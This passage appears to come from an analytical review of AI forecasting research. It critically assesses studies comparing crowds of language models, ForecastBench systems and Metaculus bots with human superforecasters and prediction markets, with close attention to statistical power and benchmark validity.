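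If many people consult similar models, they may adopt the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this in 179 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Spiro compared the crowd forecast just before November with the first one after 1 February 2023, and collected forecasts from three later models.

The crowd tended to move toward the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but it could have done so without anyone consulting a model. For example, if the crowd's forecast is 40%, the models' forecast is 70% and the event then happens, new evidence could have moved the crowd up. After adjusting for movement toward the actual outcome, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved 2.3% of the way toward the models' forecasts, or 0.7 percentage points in this example. The estimate could easily be due to chance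 (p = .36).

The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the confidence interval extends to 7.3% of the way. Nobody assigned forecasters to use a model, and Spiro doesn't know which of them did. Metaculus also combines forecasts by taking their median, which hardly moves if a few people copy a chatbot.

Timing is probably the largest limitation. The later forecasts date from about two months after ChatGPT's release, when few forecasters would have relied on it much and the models Spiro used did not yet exist. Repeating the comparison with recent questions would be difficult because it needs a baseline period when almost nobody consulted a chatbot, and no recent period qualifies.

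## Crowds of language models, and AI forecasters that need no human

Most people who used AI in Ming's pilot made less accurate forecasts than the models did alone, so it matters how accurately models can forecast without people. Three of the trial's five authors, Schoenegger, Park and Tetlock, were testing this at about the same time by pooling the answers of a crowd of models.

### Twelve models against a human crowd

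*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve language models on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, on subjects such as interest rates, literary prizes and Indian air quality. Each model was asked each question three times within 48 hours of the question's opening. The models ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 2 to much smaller free ones, and three could search the internet. The prompt included Metaculus's background text and an instruction to act as a superforecaster. The models' crowd forecast was the median of all the answers to a question, up to 36.

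The human crowd forecast was Metaculus's median at about the same time. The tournament's 925 forecasters include everyone who made at least one forecast over three months, so the number who answered any given question in its first two days may be much smaller.

The crowd of models had a Brier score of 0.20 and the human crowd 0.19 (lower is better). The models' score was better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50% (p = .026), and it did not differ significantly from the human crowd's score (p = .850).

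That last result doesn't show that the two crowds are equally accurate, because a test with only 31 questions could easily miss a large difference. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 0.07 in the models' favour to about 0.09 in the humans' favour.

To show that two scores are equal for practical purposes, researchers must choose a margin and show that the difference is smaller. In an exploratory analysis, Schoenegger and colleagues showed that the difference between the model crowd and the humans was smaller than a margin of 0.081. They note that this margin is wide. A model crowd 0.081 worse than the humans would score 0.27, which is worse than always answering 50%.

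The human crowd was also a weak benchmark. Its score of 0.19 is not reliably better than 0.25 either (p is about .09 on the published figures), whereas the human median scored 0.07 in the Metaculus tournament that ended in October 2023. The later questions may have been harder, which would count in the models' favour, or the human crowd may have done little research because its forecasts were collected so early.

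GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the crowd it belonged to. GPT-4 with internet search (0.16) and Google's Bard (0.19) also beat the crowd, and the other nine models did worse. The twelve scores average 0.23, so the crowd did better than a model picked at random would have on average, but someone who asked only the leading model at the time would have done better still. The gap between GPT-4 and most of the other models could be due to chance.

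The models also leaned towards yes, with answers averaging 57% when 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved yes. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. The evidence is weak, because 14 or fewer yeses would turn up about one time in eight even if 57% were the right average. If most of the models do share this lean, taking their median cannot remove it.

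### Showing models the human forecast

In their second study, Schoenegger and colleagues gave the human crowd's forecasts to two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, reversing the trial's design of giving people a model's help. Each model first answered the same 31 questions with a range of probabilities, and the researchers took the midpoint as its forecast. They then told the model the human median, warned it against both ignoring the crowd and relying on it too much, and asked for a revised forecast. They also calculated how a simple average of the model's first forecast and the human median would have scored.

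| Brier score | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| After seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Plain average of first forecast and human median | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Both models improved significantly, and they moved further when they started further from the human median (correlations of 0.88 and 0.87). But the plain average was more accurate than their revised forecasts (p = .011 for GPT-4 and p = .001 for Claude 2). The models may have moved too little, or by the wrong amount on particular questions. The correlations don't measure what fraction of the distance they moved, because a model that always moved a tenth of the way would have a perfect correlation.

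It is therefore safer to record the human and machine forecasts separately and combine them by a fixed rule than to let the human or the model set how much weight the other's forecast gets. The evidence for this is modest, because the comparison was exploratory and the p-values were calculated as if three runs of each question were separate questions.

A fixed rule also needs sensible weights, but the researchers don't report the human median's own score in the second study, which would help in judging them. They collected this median later than the one in the first study, and say that it was more accurate. It may also have been more accurate than the averages. The average of two forecasts has a Brier score equal to the mean of their two scores, minus a quarter of the mean squared gap between them. By this formula and the scores in the table, averaging beat the human median alone only if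 GPT-4 typically differed from it by more than about 28 percentage points, and Claude 2 by more than about 40. If the gaps were smaller, copying the human forecast would have been more accurate than averaging.

### A crowd of models against a prediction market

A larger test gave a much less favourable result. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, about 254 statements from Manifold, a prediction market where traders bet play money on events and the price serves as a probability.

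Many of the events had happened before some of the models finished training, so those models could have learned the outcomes. Douven therefore analyzed separately the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training had ended. On these, the mean of the models' forecasts scored 0.313 and the median 0.343, both clearly worse than always answering 50%. When a true statement was compared with a false one, the mean forecast was higher for the true one about half the time, no better than chance.

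Weighting the models by a formula fitted to earlier questions lowered the score to 0.241. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so the combined forecast fell when they gave a higher probability. Douven attributes the gain to the models making different errors, which a good formula can offset against each other. Caution probably explains some of the gain too. A simpler formula, which uses only the difference between two models' answers and can never give a probability below 27% or above 73%, scored 0.243. A forecaster who knows nothing about the events can get most of the way from 0.313 to 0.25 by avoiding confident mistakes.

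Douven compared the models with people on 208 questions, including those whose outcomes the models might have known. The models' mean scored 0.266, and the market price in August 2025, when the newest models' training ended, scored 0.132. The dates don't match closely, because about three quarters of the questions had already resolved by then and their last price was the closing price. The comparison is cleaner for GPT-5.4, whose training ended in September 2024, before 181 of the 208 questions resolved. It scored 0.347, and the market price at that date scored 0.204.

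Douven sees no conflict with the earlier study, and argues that a market is much harder to match than a tournament median. The median pools volunteers' judgments at one moment, while traders in a market bet repeatedly, react to each other and bring in specialist knowledge. This may well be right, but it can't explain why the models did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which involves no people. Douven's models received a single sentence and a date, and had to answer briefly from memory. The models in the 2023 study had background text, questions that had only just opened, and in three cases internet access. Lack of information seems at least as important as which human forecasts the models were compared with.

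### Parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench

The strongest AI forecasters now search for news. ForecastBench, a benchmark that Karger and Tetlock helped create, scores such systems on a steady supply of new questions. Half the questions concern data series such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from a company called Cassi AI. Its system breaks a question into smaller ones and, unlike Douven's crowd, searches for recent information. It then collects forecasts from a small crowd of models and has another model examine their reasoning before it produces a final forecast.

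Tests found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and Cassi's system (p = .41) or systems from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between .14 and .16). As with the twelve models in 2023, this does not show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute calls parity only "likely". On the market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median.

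Good Judgment objects that the human scores date from 2024. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, so they and the current AI systems have answered entirely different questions. To compare forecasters across different market questions, the benchmark subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on 57 questions where the market scored 0.100, so they beat it by 0.017. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on later questions. Calling these results equal assumes that markets were about as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024.

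Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. In its own research from the tournament years, teams were more accurate than individuals. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems rely on the market prices that the benchmark supplies, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

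Dominus found that the benchmark's own test models did much better with the market price than without it, scoring 68.1 rather than 51.5 on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so the models' access to prices is no particular reason to think the benchmark favours AI.

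The age of the human scores is the more serious problem, and the institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. It plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### Professionals and AI systems on the same questions

Metaculus avoids this problem by having both sides forecast in the same season. In its tournaments, which Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes, developers enter automated forecasters, or bots, and a group of professionals picked for their record forecasts some of the same questions. Wilson published the latest results on 1 December 2026, comparing a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots:

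| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals, per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero would mean that the teams were equally accurate. The points are 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two sides gave to what happened. A deficit of 20 points is like giving 65% to an event that happened when the professionals gave it 80%, and a deficit of 0.26 points is like giving it 79.8%.

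The summer difference could easily be due to chance (p = .935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either the professionals or the bots could still have a modest real advantage. A gap as large as those of 2025 would be hard to reconcile with the data. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited Metaculus for the claim that professionals had won every season "by a large margin", but that claim was already out of date.

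Individually, the professionals still did better than the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the first ten places, down from nine the season before. Since the two teams scored nearly the same, pooling seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals. But it helped only when the bots were good. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which is consistent with the 2023 result that GPT-4 did better alone than when pooled with weaker models.

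AI systems have also begun to win open competitions. An AI finished third in the Metaculus Cup for spring 2026, and an AI then won a seasonal cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such results to exhibition matches and considers them weaker evidence than strict head-to-head tests. He had some reason to play them up, since he works with the company whose system came third in the spring.

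### Whether people still add anything

The trial paper's comparison with chess suggests that people will improve on AI's forecasts only for a time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* instead argues for superforecasters working with AI, on the grounds that machines depend on past data and people judge better when data is sparse and conditions are changing.

The speed of recent progress supports the chess comparison. In a survey published in February 2026, which Good Judgment discusses, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI systems had roughly matched it by July 2026. Many of the superforecasters also said that passing the benchmark would mean little, partly because AI has an advantage on questions about weather, sport and finance that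 mainly require looking up data.

To support its position, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system that relied heavily on market prices did about as well as the market, while superforecasters did better, by Good Judgment's account. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters' probability of a cut was 100%, the market's was a little over 90%, and the AI's was at times below 90%. The test is small because the Federal Reserve decides on rates only eight times a year, and probability differences of that size change a Brier score by about 0.01. Good Judgment also reports that AI has not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, but calls this "a small sample" and gives no figures.

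Some kinds of question may remain harder for AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Researchers Alexander spoke to thought the best superforecasters were still ahead on these. People have no clear advantage in forecasting the progress of AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters both gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI has since solved one.

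None of this evidence directly compares superforecasters using today's AI with that AI alone. The Metaculus results may be closer to such a comparison than they appear, because de Neufville points out that top human forecasters already use AI for research. If the professionals used AI in the summer, then people with AI had no detectable advantage over a team of bots.

A human forecast could still be useful when averaged with an AI forecast of about equal accuracy. Suppose a superforecaster and an AI system both have a Brier score of 0.10. If their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the average scores 0.09. If they differ by only 10 points, it scores 0.0975, an improvement that may be too small to justify a professional's fee.
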